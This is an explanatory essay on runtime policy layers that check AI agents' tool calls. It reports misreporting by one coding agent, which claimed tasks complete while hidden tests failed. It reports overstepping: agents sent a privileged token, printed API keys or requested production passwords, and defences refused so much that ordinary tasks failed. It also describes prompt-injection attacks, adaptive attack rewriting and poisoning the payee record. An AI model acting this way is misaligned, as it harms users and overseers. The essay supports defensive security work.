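# The limits of runtime policy layers for AI agents

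## What is a runtime policy layer, and what is it meant to guarantee?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model produces only text. To read a file, query a database or send money, it writes a tool call, a request to run a function, command or service with stated arguments. The harness, the program around the model, extracts this request from the model's output, runs it, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A runtime policy layer is software in this loop, outside the model, that checks each proposed action before it runs and allows it, denies it, or refers it to a person for approval.

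The check sits outside the model because nobody can be sure what the model will request. The model may misunderstand its task, or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or e-mail, an attack called prompt injection. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness of that name and treats the model inside it as unreliable rather than malicious. The model may propose any action, but the harness holds the authority to act.

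Consider a company that lets an agent pay its invoices, under these rules:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Allow |
| Read the supplier list | Allow |
| Pay a supplier on the list | Allow, up to €1,000 a payment and 20 payments a day |
| Anything else | Deny |

Because of the last row, the agent cannot add a supplier to the list, change a supplier's bank details, send an e-mail or run a command on the company's machines, although nobody wrote a rule against any of these. The two payment limits cap the agent's total payments at €20,000 a day.

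### From proposal to payment

Suppose a registered supplier e-mails an invoice for €640. The harness gives the model its task, a description of the tools and the text of the e-mail, and the model outputs a proposal to pay the supplier €640. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. Jin and colleagues give pseudocode for what their harness does next.

The harness first rewrites the proposed call as a standard record containing an identifier, the tool's name, the decoded arguments, the capability that name refers to and some metadata. If the record is malformed or names an unknown tool, the model gets an error message. Otherwise the harness applies the decision function that Jin and colleagues define. This function takes the tool, the arguments, the current session state and the policy in force, and returns one of three verdicts: the call may run, it may not run, or the harness must first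 ask a person.

A rule consists of an outcome and three tests, on the tool's name, the arguments, and the state, and it applies only when all three tests succeed. In the invoice agent's payment rule, the name test picks out the payment tool and the argument test checks the payee and the amount. The daily limit requires a state test because a payment's arguments do not include the number of earlier payments.

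The order of the rules also matters. Jin and colleagues put a few fixed prohibitions first, followed by a check for read-only sessions, any denials specific to the current task, the host's own rules, and the presets of a general permission mode. The task-specific denials come early so that a broader permission cannot cancel them. If no rule matches, the harness prompts a person when the tool is marked "requires confirmation" and otherwise allows the call.

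That final step is the reverse of the last row in the invoice agent's table. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), recommended that a system refuse access unless a rule grants it, which they called fail-safe defaults. One reason is that a missing permission is easier to notice than a missing prohibition, because work stops and someone complains when the agent can't do something it needs to do. Jin and colleagues describe their procedure as failing closed when authority is unclear. It does refuse malformed calls and unknown tools, but it allows calls to a known tool that no rule covers and nobody marked for confirmation. A company that wanted the invoice agent's table on this harness would have to add "deny everything" as the last of its own rules.

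The €640 payment passes the check. The enforcement point is where the system allows or stops an action, and Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that it belongs at the moment of the tool call. If the agent instead gets a broad credential at the start of a session and is trusted from then on, nothing checks whether this payment, for this task, falls within what the company delegated. After the check, the payment tool sends the order to the bank, which transfers the money. The harness logs the decision and the result, removes anything sensitive from the reply, and returns it to the model. The harness can no longer control the payment. Jin and colleagues state that their harness cannot guarantee how an outside service behaves once a permitted request has reached it.

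If the invoice had been for €6,400, the harness would have denied the call and sent the model a message saying so. A denial does not end the session. The model reads the message and may propose something else, so the layer has to handle every later attempt correctly as well.

### The parts of a policy layer

Allow, deny and ask rules are the most visible part of a runtime policy layer. Many harnesses bundle them into modes so that users do not have to write each rule by hand. The Agentao harness has a read-only mode, a mode for editing files within one project, a mode with broad access, and a planning mode in which the agent may explore but not change anything.

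Rules of this kind examine the tool call, which can be a poor description of what will happen. For example, a command that starts a program reveals little about what the program will do. A sandbox addresses this at a lower level by using the operating system or a container to restrict which files and processes the program can reach, regardless of the call's arguments. Similarly, a network allow-list permits connections only to named destinations, which for the invoice agent would be the mail server, the supplier database and the bank.

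Scoped credentials are keys and tokens that give the agent's tools only limited access to other services. If the bank issues the invoice agent a credential that cannot authorise more than €1,000 at a time, the bank enforces that limit even when the company's own rule check fails. An otherwise restrictive sandbox can still contain credentials that the agent should not have. In an experiment on coding agents by Sandeep Dhuri, each agent ran as a low-privilege user in a container that could reach only the model vendor's service and a local test server. Dhuri's software had also mistakenly left four vendors' keys in every container, where the network restrictions could not keep them from the agents. One agent printed all four keys while listing its settings, but no agent used another vendor's key.

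Some harnesses use a model, called a permission classifier, instead of a fixed rule or a person to decide whether a proposed action may run. The classifier can handle actions that no rule covers, but it also reintroduces some of the unpredictability that the policy layer exists to contain. Its error rate has to be measured.

### Instructions and enforced rules

The company could instead write its four rules into the model's instructions and skip the policy layer. Software teams do something similar when they keep a prose rules file in a repository for coding agents to read before they start work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026), a single-author preprint, set out to compare such a file with an enforced gate.

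Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file and gave it to four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. He switched off the vendors' own permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone, and had the agents work through small repositories with hidden tests. He also gave three of the four agents tasks with built-in boundaries. In one set, the approved route to a service refused the request, while an older route marked "do not use" would have worked. In another, the agent's token had expired, and a more powerful token was in a nearby file beside instructions for a destructive command. A third set contained a planted instruction to send the token elsewhere, and a fourth recommended a made-up software package. For all these tasks, Dhuri added a rule about the boundary to the file. In the first three sets, he could also place a gate in front of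 the service, which filtered requests using a fixed table of forbidden ones and no model.

On ordinary work, the file's effect depended on which agent read it. Codex CLI passed 99.0 percent of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7 percent with it, while the other agents' results changed by less than 2.5 points. The drop came from a line about idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex CLI added them to routes where the task didn't call for them, although another line in the file limited it to exactly what the task asked. In 11 of its 36 steps, it then reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests had passed, and Dhuri concedes that Codex CLI's reading of the line was defensible. The other three agents read the line differently, however. Even if the line was badly written, the limit on an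 invoice agent's payments should not depend on which model the company runs.

With the gate in place, the agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the file and 2 with it. OpenCode made all of these attempts, and the gate blocked all 11 requests involved. Without the gate and with a neutral file, requests of the same kind reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in 3 of those runs.

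An error in Dhuri's script put the gate in front of every run at these three boundaries, both with the rules file and with no file. The experiment therefore can't show how often agents would have crossed them without the gate, and 15 runs in each condition were too few for a statistical conclusion. The results show that the gate held and that most agents never tested it, but not that the file was useless. Without the file, OpenCode sent the powerful token to the service in all 5 of its runs. With the file, the token never arrived, though the gate had to block one attempt. Dhuri also cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which adding a single sentence raised the share of choices where agents followed the existing code, rather than an outdated instruction file, from 4.2 to 91.4 percent.

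Instructions can change what a model proposes, sometimes a great deal, while enforcement acts on whatever the model proposes. In one direct comparison that Dhuri reports from other work, a system called ContextCov, which turns the prose of a rules file into checks outside the model, reached 88.3 percent compliance, against 67.0 percent for the same rules in the prompt alone. Moving the rules out of the prompt clearly helped, but doing so does not by itself guarantee compliance. Dhuri's own gate let through anything its table did not list, and it could work only because he knew every boundary in advance.

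### The reference monitor

The standard for judging an enforcement mechanism is half a century older than today's agents. In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that the unsolved problem was the malicious user with legitimate access, whom a barrier around the machine cannot stop. The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

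Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that any exempt program becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

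Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. To read or write files, however, the program had to call the operating system, which ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is treated as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. As evidence that it could be tampered with, Anderson cited the record of successful break-ins.

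For the invoice agent, tamper-proof means that the agent can change neither the rules nor the supplier list, which is in effect part of the payment rule. Always invoked means that the agent cannot reach the bank without going through the check. Jin and colleagues offer a partial test of this, in which the log must show a permission decision, then a start, then an end for every executed call. A missing decision reveals a fault, but an effect produced outside the tool system would leave no log entry. The check must also be small enough to verify. The four-row table easily meets this requirement, but the code that interprets the table must meet it too. A permission classifier does not, since nobody can examine a large model's answer to every possible request. A classifier may still be useful, but confidence in it has to rest on its error rates.

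Testing alone cannot show that a mechanism is secure. The Air Force already used "tiger teams" to try to break into its systems, and Anderson observed that when such a team fails, it shows only that the system's security is unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why three years later. A secure system must prevent every unauthorised use, and proving that it does requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

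The guarantee is therefore conditional and rather narrow. If the mechanism meets Anderson's requirements, no action that the rules forbid will take effect through it. The guarantee does not cover whether the permitted actions are wise or serve the company's purpose. Anderson also assumed that the system could identify its users and that the hardware worked.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

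The value of this guarantee depends on what the rules permit. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from errors and attacks, even ones nobody predicted. The invoice agent follows the principle fairly closely, because it can read one mailbox instead of all the company's mail, and it can read the supplier list but not edit it. Its payment limits follow the principle only if they are no higher than the work requires. For a company that pays five invoices a day, a limit of 20 payments is higher than the job requires.

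A program that has only the permissions it needs can still use them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user told the compiler to save debugging output and named the billing file as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

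The compiler was the deputy because it acted for someone else with powers of its own. Security researchers call such powers ambient authority, meaning permissions that a program can use for any request without showing whom it is acting for. One remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. If the compiler had needed a ticket from the user for the output file, the user could not have supplied one for the billing file.

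An agent is a deputy of this kind, and it is fairly easily influenced by the text it reads. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who asks for a task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. They also note that the agent needs permission to read an e-mail inbox, which contains text that strangers wrote. Anyone who knows the address of the invoice mailbox can put text in front of the model just before it proposes a payment. The sender can therefore try to influence how the agent uses its authority over the company's money without having any such authority. Surapani and colleagues want the check at the tool call to cover who delegated the authority and where the content that prompted the action came from. The invoice agent's table tests the payee, the amount and the count, but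 neither of these.

Even if a policy layer meets all of Anderson's requirements, harm can still occur in three ways. The rule may be wrong, so the layer enforces something its author didn't intend. The rule may be right, but the harm may go undetected because each control monitors something else. Or the rule may be correctly written and enforced but still permit the harmful action.

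## How much does a policy layer reduce what a misbehaving agent can do?

A policy layer that works as intended makes a harmful outcome take more attempts, steps or resources. It also caps the loss an agent can cause with its permissions before someone stops it. An attacker who can retry easily weakens the first protection but not the second, so it matters which one a control provides.

### Cost

Suppose a check misses 5 percent of harmful attempts, each independently of the others. A misbehaving agent then needs 20 attempts on average instead of one, and it can make 20 tool calls in a few minutes. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If retries are unlimited, a better check only delays this. With a miss rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 2 percent after 20 attempts but 63 percent after 1,000.

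Limiting retries is often easier than improving the check. If the harness stops the agent after three refusals, the attacker's chance of success falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. But the count has to carry over between sessions. If every invoice e-mail starts a new session with the count at zero, seven e-mails give the attacker 21 attempts and a 66 percent chance of success.

Real attempts are not fully independent. A fixed rule produces the same result for the same request in the same state, so resending a refused payment achieves nothing, while a harmful request the rule fails to cover gets through every time. Models vary more from one attempt to the next, and NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that repeating each attack gives a more realistic picture of the risk. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repetition raised the average success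 rate in the US government's tests from 57 to 80 percent. Two independent attempts would already have reached 82 percent, so some attacks must have kept failing.

### The ceiling of harm

The invoice agent can lose at most €20,000 a day because it is limited to 20 payments a day. If the company reconciles its accounts every three days, an agent that starts misbehaving just after a reconciliation can pay out €60,000 before anyone notices. The same agent could empty an account holding €2 million if it had an unrestricted credential for it.

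Retries do not help the attacker here, because the layer denies the 21st payment of the day no matter how many times the agent attempts it. A more persuasive e-mail may make the agent try more often, but it does not give the agent new permissions. This holds only if the agent cannot change the limit or reach the bank by another route, as Anderson requires.

The company can lower the ceiling without getting better at recognising attacks. If it normally pays five invoices a day, it can cut the limit to five payments and reconcile daily, which reduces the ceiling from €60,000 to €5,000. The work is bookkeeping, and the lower ceiling holds even if every attack fools the model.

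These figures measure money that leaves the account, some of which the company may get back, since every payment goes to a registered supplier. The maximum harm from leaked information is harder to calculate. The agent can read only one mailbox, but a leak can't be undone, and one leaked contract may do more harm than a thousand routine invoices.

### AgentDojo and the NOMOS experiments

Researchers usually test these controls on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in four suites: banking, travel, Slack messaging and a general workspace. *AgentCap* (2026) used a version with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. None of AgentDojo's tools is malicious. As *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) explains, the attacker places instructions in the output of an ordinary tool to try to make the agent misuse tools it also needs for its real work.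 The main scores are the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a fixed gate on all four suites. A language model turns a written policy into rules once, before deployment, and the gate then applies them without a model. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so if an injected instruction convinces the agent that the user has approved a transfer, that belief doesn't affect the gate's decision.

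AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each suite. The banking page produced three rules. Money may go only to payees named by the user or listed in the transaction history, a new password must come from the user, and the agent may not make changes the user did not ask for. They then ran two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.3 70B, with and without the gate.

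| Model | Suite | Attack success, no gate | With gate, reported | With gate, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma | Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma | Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Gemma | Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama | Banking | 44.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama | Slack | 59.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama | Travel | 60.7% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
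| Llama | Workspace | 13.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The reported rate is AgentDojo's score. The executed rate counts only the successes in which a harmful call that changes something ran. The two differ most for Llama on Slack, where all eleven reported successes involved one goal that AgentDojo scores from the calls an agent issues, whether or not they run. The gate refused all of those calls, and the attacker's user never joined the workspace. On travel, most reported successes required only that the agent recommend a place to visit, which involves no tool call for a gate to check.

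The banking result is due to the gate rather than to a cautious model. With the gate in place, Gemma still attempted the attacker's call in 122 of 288 runs, compared with 142 without it, and the gate blocked all 122 attempts. The attacks still deceived the agent about as often, but it could no longer pay the attacker.

In 8 of the 288 Gemma runs and 11 of the 140 Llama runs, the agent still made a payment that the injection had ordered, to somebody already in the transaction history. The Llama payments totalled $41,250, including four instalments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues say that the policy permits these payments. Its rule on payees does, but its rule against changes that the user did not request seems to forbid them. The gate counted any payment to a known payee as requested. None of the three rules limited the amount. The invoice agent's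 €1,000 limit would have stopped all four instalments, whoever the payee was.

The written policy had a clearer gap on the travel suite. Llama e-mailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named in the request. The policy prohibited this only when the user had not named the address, so even a perfect translation of the policy into rules would have allowed the e-mail. On the workspace suite, Llama deleted 37 of the user's e-mails across eight runs on an attacker's orders. AgentDojo did not count these runs as successful attacks because the attacker's main goal, sending data out, had failed, so the executed rate leaves out this damage.

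Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves, partly with the attacks in view, which makes the low rates less surprising. Their better evidence comes from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with its own policies. They used a separate, hand-written set of rules to check every call that changed a record. The share of these calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent in the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent in the retail tasks. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses for which the gate had no rule. All three authors work for the company that owns the system, and the company has not released the code, so outsiders can check the printed rules but cannot rerun the gate.

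Yu and colleagues also tested other defences with the Gemma model on the banking suite. Attacks succeeded 31.9 percent of the time when the defence repeated the user's request in the prompt, and 11.8 percent when it removed tools that the task did not seem to need. With Progent, which has a model write a new policy for each task, they succeeded 5.6 percent of the time. Most of Progent's failures were in tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account, so a policy based on the request could not specify who should receive the money.

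### How refusing a call can help the agent finish its task

A gate can raise an agent's success rate even though it refuses some of the agent's calls. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports this result on the τ²-bench airline tasks. Adding four small checks in front of the tools that change bookings raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a cheap and now old model, from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 runs. A second set of 750 runs with different random seeds gave almost the same gain.

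The airline's tools accept any well-formed request. A customer might ask to cancel a ticket that cannot be cancelled under the policy. If the agent forgets the rule and calls the cancellation tool, the tool confirms that the booking exists and cancels it. The tool returns no error, the agent reports success, and the database is wrong. Reddy and colleagues found that 78 percent of failures were silent in this way. A check that looks up the fare and booking time would refuse the call and give the reason. The booking would stay intact, and the agent could still explain the rule to the customer, as the task required.

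Success rose mostly on the tasks where the checks intervened. On the 26 tasks in which a check refused something, it rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. The check used the booking record rather than the customer's claims, and agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 runs, compared with at most one of 16 for agents without them.

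An agent does not always recover after a refusal. In another task, it kept running into the same refusal and failed all five runs. The checks also add little where a tool already enforces its own rules. Most tools in the retail tasks do so, and success there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent with the checks. The drop could be due to chance, and Reddy and colleagues trace most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries.

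The study did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well, and the reason attached to each refusal may account for some of the improvement. The checks also let a call through if they crash, which avoids false denials in an experiment but would be a poor choice for a bank payment. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, in a single set of runs that the paper calls suggestive.

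### Fewer attempts or fewer effects?

A policy layer might also discourage an agent from attempting forbidden actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested for this effect in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models simulated tools in regulated fields such as medicine and finance, while users tried to talk the models into misusing protected data. They ran each scenario with no monitoring, with silent monitoring, and with enforcement, which blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results.

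Enforcement did not measurably reduce the share of runs with a forbidden attempt. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 percentage points, and the experiment could not reliably detect effects smaller than 10 to 13 points. The design also made this result likely, because a model learned about the enforcement only when the layer denied a call, and by then the run already counted as containing a forbidden attempt. A test of whether denials deter forbidden attempts would have to count the attempts after the first denial or tell the model the rules in advance.

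Instructions changed how often agents attempted forbidden calls. When Cartagena and Teixeira told GPT-5.2 to check that each action was authorised, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31 to 73 percent. Instructions similarly influenced what agents proposed in Dhuri's experiment.

Enforcement reduced leaks in all six models but did not eliminate them. Cartagena and Teixeira counted a leak when a model attempted a forbidden call and personal data then appeared in its reply. The leak rate fell by between 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31 for GLM-4.7. Judging from the published averages, about two thirds of GLM-4.7's runs leaked without enforcement and a little over a third leaked with it.

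In one run with enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised in its reasoning that the user was trying to manipulate it, but still requested four production passwords and keys because it assumed the tools had their own access controls. The policy layer blocked the requests, and without it the tools would have returned the secrets. A single transcript cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will be careful when controls are in place, or that the controls it expects actually exist.

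### False denials, delay and lost usefulness

Yu and colleagues also measured how their gate affected ordinary tasks when there was no attack. With Gemma, the completion rate fell from 75.0 to 70.0 percent on travel, from 79.2 to 70.8 percent on banking, from 87.5 to 65.0 percent on workspace, and from 90.5 to 14.3 percent on Slack. The drops on travel and banking could be due to chance. Small differences on AgentDojo also need caution because *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* found that adding alarming words to a tool's name lowered completion by 5.4 points on tasks that needed the tool.

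The loss on Slack occurs because the gate lets the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user has named. A typical Slack task is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team, so the agent has to open a link that it found by reading. An attacker's link reaches the agent the same way, and the gate cannot distinguish the two. In an earlier version of the Slack rules, one rule never took effect, and the agent completed 57.1 percent of ordinary tasks while 14.3 percent of attacks succeeded. After Yu and colleagues repaired the rule, no attacks succeeded, but completion dropped to 14.3 percent.

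The invoice agent is in a better position because its supplier list exists before any e-mail arrives. When a new supplier sends a genuine invoice, somebody still has to add the supplier to the list before the agent can pay. That delay is probably worth accepting for payments, but the same kind of rule would remove most of the reason for having an assistant whose job is to act on whatever it finds in its messages.

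Even a simple check can be badly wrong. When Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution, their cancellation check was right in all 161 of its refusals, but their baggage check was right in only 2 of 42. Cartagena and Teixeira found that their rules flagged 3.8 percent of legitimate runs. More than half of the flagged runs came from DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to request more data than it needed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites other work in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but also raised an alarm in 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

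Rules also transfer poorly to new work. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, used a model to write policies from examples and checked them with a logic solver. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks than AgentDojo, an agent completed 76.7 percent of ordinary tasks without a defence, 60.0 percent under a policy built from other AgentDyn examples, and 10.0 percent under a policy built from AgentDojo examples. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo policy.

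An attack success rate means little without the task completion rate. Zhang and colleagues also ran their own adaptations of two stricter designs, CaMeL and ACE, on the AgentDyn benchmark. No attack succeeded against either adaptation, but neither completed any ordinary tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, likewise attributes many of the low attack success rates it measured to defences that refuse too much.

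Fixed rules add little delay. The NOMOS gate took about 3 microseconds per decision. Yu and colleagues also built a checker that used a language model to read the conversation before each call that would change a record. The average airline run took 74 percent longer with this checker than with the gate, and the agent's success rate was not significantly different with the strongest checking model. These results don't show whether such a checker catches harm that fixed rules miss.

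### What a fixed benchmark leaves out

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts written in advance, but a real attacker can revise an attempt that fails. *AutoDojo* (2026) imitates this with a program that rewrites the injected text based only on whether the last attempt succeeded. It needed few attempts and no access to the model's internals, and it raised the attack success rate against many defences that had looked strong against the fixed texts. Defences did best when the user's request specified exactly what the agent should do, and much worse when the request left the details to a document the attacker could edit, as "Pay this bill" does.

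A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can also come from the model alone. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, only 3 to 7 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against four models with no defence. A policy layer that cuts such a rate to zero has stopped the few old attacks that still worked, which is weak evidence that it would stop new ones. In a public competition that NIST helped to analyse, by contrast, participants could learn from each failed attempt. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models.

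Policy layers have had little adaptive testing. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, in which Progent withstood a single attack template on AgentDojo. Yu and colleagues ran another on their own gate. They rewrote the banking attacks to claim that the user had approved the change and that the payee was already known. The agent attempted the attacker's call in 61 of 144 runs, and the gate refused it every time, but in 7 runs the agent paid a known payee instead.

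This is some evidence that rewording an attack does not help against a rule that does not depend on wording. But Yu and colleagues call it an internal stress test, because they wrote both the attack and the defence. Their attacker could only make claims in text. They did not test an attacker who could alter the transaction history, which the gate uses to determine which payees are known. Such an attacker could succeed without persuading the model or defeating the rule, because the gate would correctly apply its rule to a false record.

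## How do policies come to be misconfigured, and how often?

A policy layer enforces its rules as written, including any mistakes. A misconfiguration is a rule or setting that permits what its author meant to forbid, or forbids what the author meant to allow. People tend to notice quickly when a rule forbids too much, but a rule that permits too much can stay in place for years because everything the author expects to work still works.

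### A limit in the wrong unit

Suppose the administrator who writes the invoice agent's payment rule wants to limit each payment to €1,000. She enters 100000 because she is used to an accounting system that stores amounts in cents, but the payment tool takes amounts in euros. The harness compares the number in the tool call with the number in the rule, so it lets the agent pay up to €100,000 at a time. At 20 payments a day, the daily ceiling rises from €20,000 to €2 million.

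Daily use would not reveal the error. A €640 invoice still goes through, and so does a €6,400 invoice that the harness should have refused, but the supplier has no reason to complain. The log shows a permission decision before every payment, and the mechanism can still meet all three of Anderson's requirements. If the administrator had made the opposite mistake and written 1000 for a tool that counts in cents, the agent could have paid no more than €10 at a time, and someone would probably have corrected the limit the same morning.

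A separate €1,000 limit at the bank would still apply. But if a script sets both limits from one settings file, the bank's limit may be wrong too.

### Other ways to write the wrong rule

The unit error arises when a programmer turns a written policy that states an amount of money into a rule that contains only a number. A programmer can also leave out a clause, as happened with two clauses of the retail policy in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

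Wildcards are a more common cause of misconfiguration. A wildcard is a symbol that matches anything, and people use it because listing every permitted command is tedious. A developer who wants a coding agent to run Python scripts without asking might allow any command that begins with "python". But the Python interpreter runs any program it is given, so the rule also allows programs that delete files or send them elsewhere.

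Credentials can be too broad in the same way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant that summarises the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two read-only tools, but one common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository its user can reach.

Sometimes nobody writes a rule for a tool, and the default applies. In Jin and colleagues' harness, an administrator who adds a tool without writing a rule for it or marking it for confirmation permits everything the tool can do.

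Two correct rules can also make a wrong policy if the harness applies them in an unexpected order. Suppose the company has a dispute with a supplier and adds a rule denying payments to it. Some systems act on the first rule that matches. If the new rule sits below the general rule allowing payments to suppliers on the list, the harness allows the payment and never checks the denial. In a system where any denial overrides any permission, the same two rules would stop the payment.

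In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user's own rules apply before a permission classifier reviews the agent's tool calls. A broad allow-rule would therefore let commands skip the classifier, but auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode, so someone who reads only the file cannot tell what the agent may do.

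### Old permissions and failed checks

A correct rule can become wrong later. The company might raise the payment limit to €5,000 for a week in December and forget to lower it, or keep a supplier on the list three years after its last invoice. An unused permission causes no errors, so nothing draws attention to it.

Cequence, a security vendor, paid for a survey of 202 IT and security leaders and reports that most of their organisations relied on periodic reviews or on permissions they set once and never revisited. They had also paused indefinitely or abandoned 31 percent of their agent pilots, many of which left working credentials behind. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94 percent of the leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent had done the work to ensure it.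 Cequence has an interest in showing a gap between confidence and practice, but this gap is large enough that some of it is probably real.

One remedy is to make permissions expire. In Parkinson and colleagues' proposed design, an agent has a small set of permanent permissions and gets any others temporarily. In their example settings, temporary read permissions last at most 60 minutes and write permissions at most 20. The system also suggests removing permanent permissions that the agent hasn't used for some time, and the owner decides whether to remove them. If a forgotten permission has expired or been removed, the agent's next request that needs it is refused, and somebody will notice. Parkinson and colleagues have so far only simulated the design on an invented example, and they warn that owners could still approve one reasonable addition after another until the agent has far too many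 permissions.

A check can also break while it is running. If the harness needs the supplier list to check a payment and the database doesn't respond, the harness can refuse the payment, in which case the company pays no invoices until the database recovers. Or it can let the payment through, which engineers call failing open. Reddy and colleagues chose this option for their airline checks.

A policy can also fail open by accident. The invoice agent's daily limit depends on a count of earlier payments. If the program that keeps the count resets it to zero on restarting, the harness applies the correct limit to a false count. Two restarts in a day would allow 60 payments, and someone reading the rule would find nothing wrong with it.

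### How common are broad settings?

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's data on the settings of Claude Code users in June 2026. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 percent had written a rule by hand that allowed some shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

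Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed everything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24 percent of active users had done so. Either way, that is a lot of people, and Anthropic adds that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

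These settings are broad, but they haven't been shown to be mistakes. A developer who runs the agent in a disposable container may switch off the prompts on purpose, and the figures don't show what each user intended or what a sandbox would have stopped. Anthropic also published the figures while arguing for its own classifier as the new default. They do record actual behavior, though, while most surveys rely on self-reports.

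Papers on agent permissions, including the one by Parkinson and colleagues, often cite an older figure that 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows have more access than they need. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs when something happens in a code repository, for example to test each change. The figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which used activity records from 2019 to July 2021 to collect 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories.

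At the time, GitHub let every workflow change the repository unless the author added a field that restricted its permissions. Koishybayev and colleagues found this field in only about 900 workflows, or 0.2 percent. The other 99.8 percent used the default. That 99.8 percent therefore reflects GitHub's choice of default much more than 446,000 separate decisions by developers. GitLab, a competitor, did not give pipelines write access to the code by default.

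The study probably also overstates how much of this access was unnecessary. Koishybayev and colleagues found their repositories by looking for changes and messages from GitHub's automation account, which favours workflows that are supposed to write something. They counted write access as excessive without testing whether each workflow needed it. But developers who did set the field often set it loosely, restricting only 62 percent of the 900 workflows to reading.

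Later work suggests that workflows still commonly omitted the permissions field. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no permissions declaration in 71.2 percent of the workflows it examined. Its three highest-risk findings were all omissions. More obviously dangerous practices were rare; for example, 5.8 percent of workflows used outside code from a branch that the code's owner could change at any time. A missing declaration does not always give a workflow write access, because a repository's owner can choose a narrower default.

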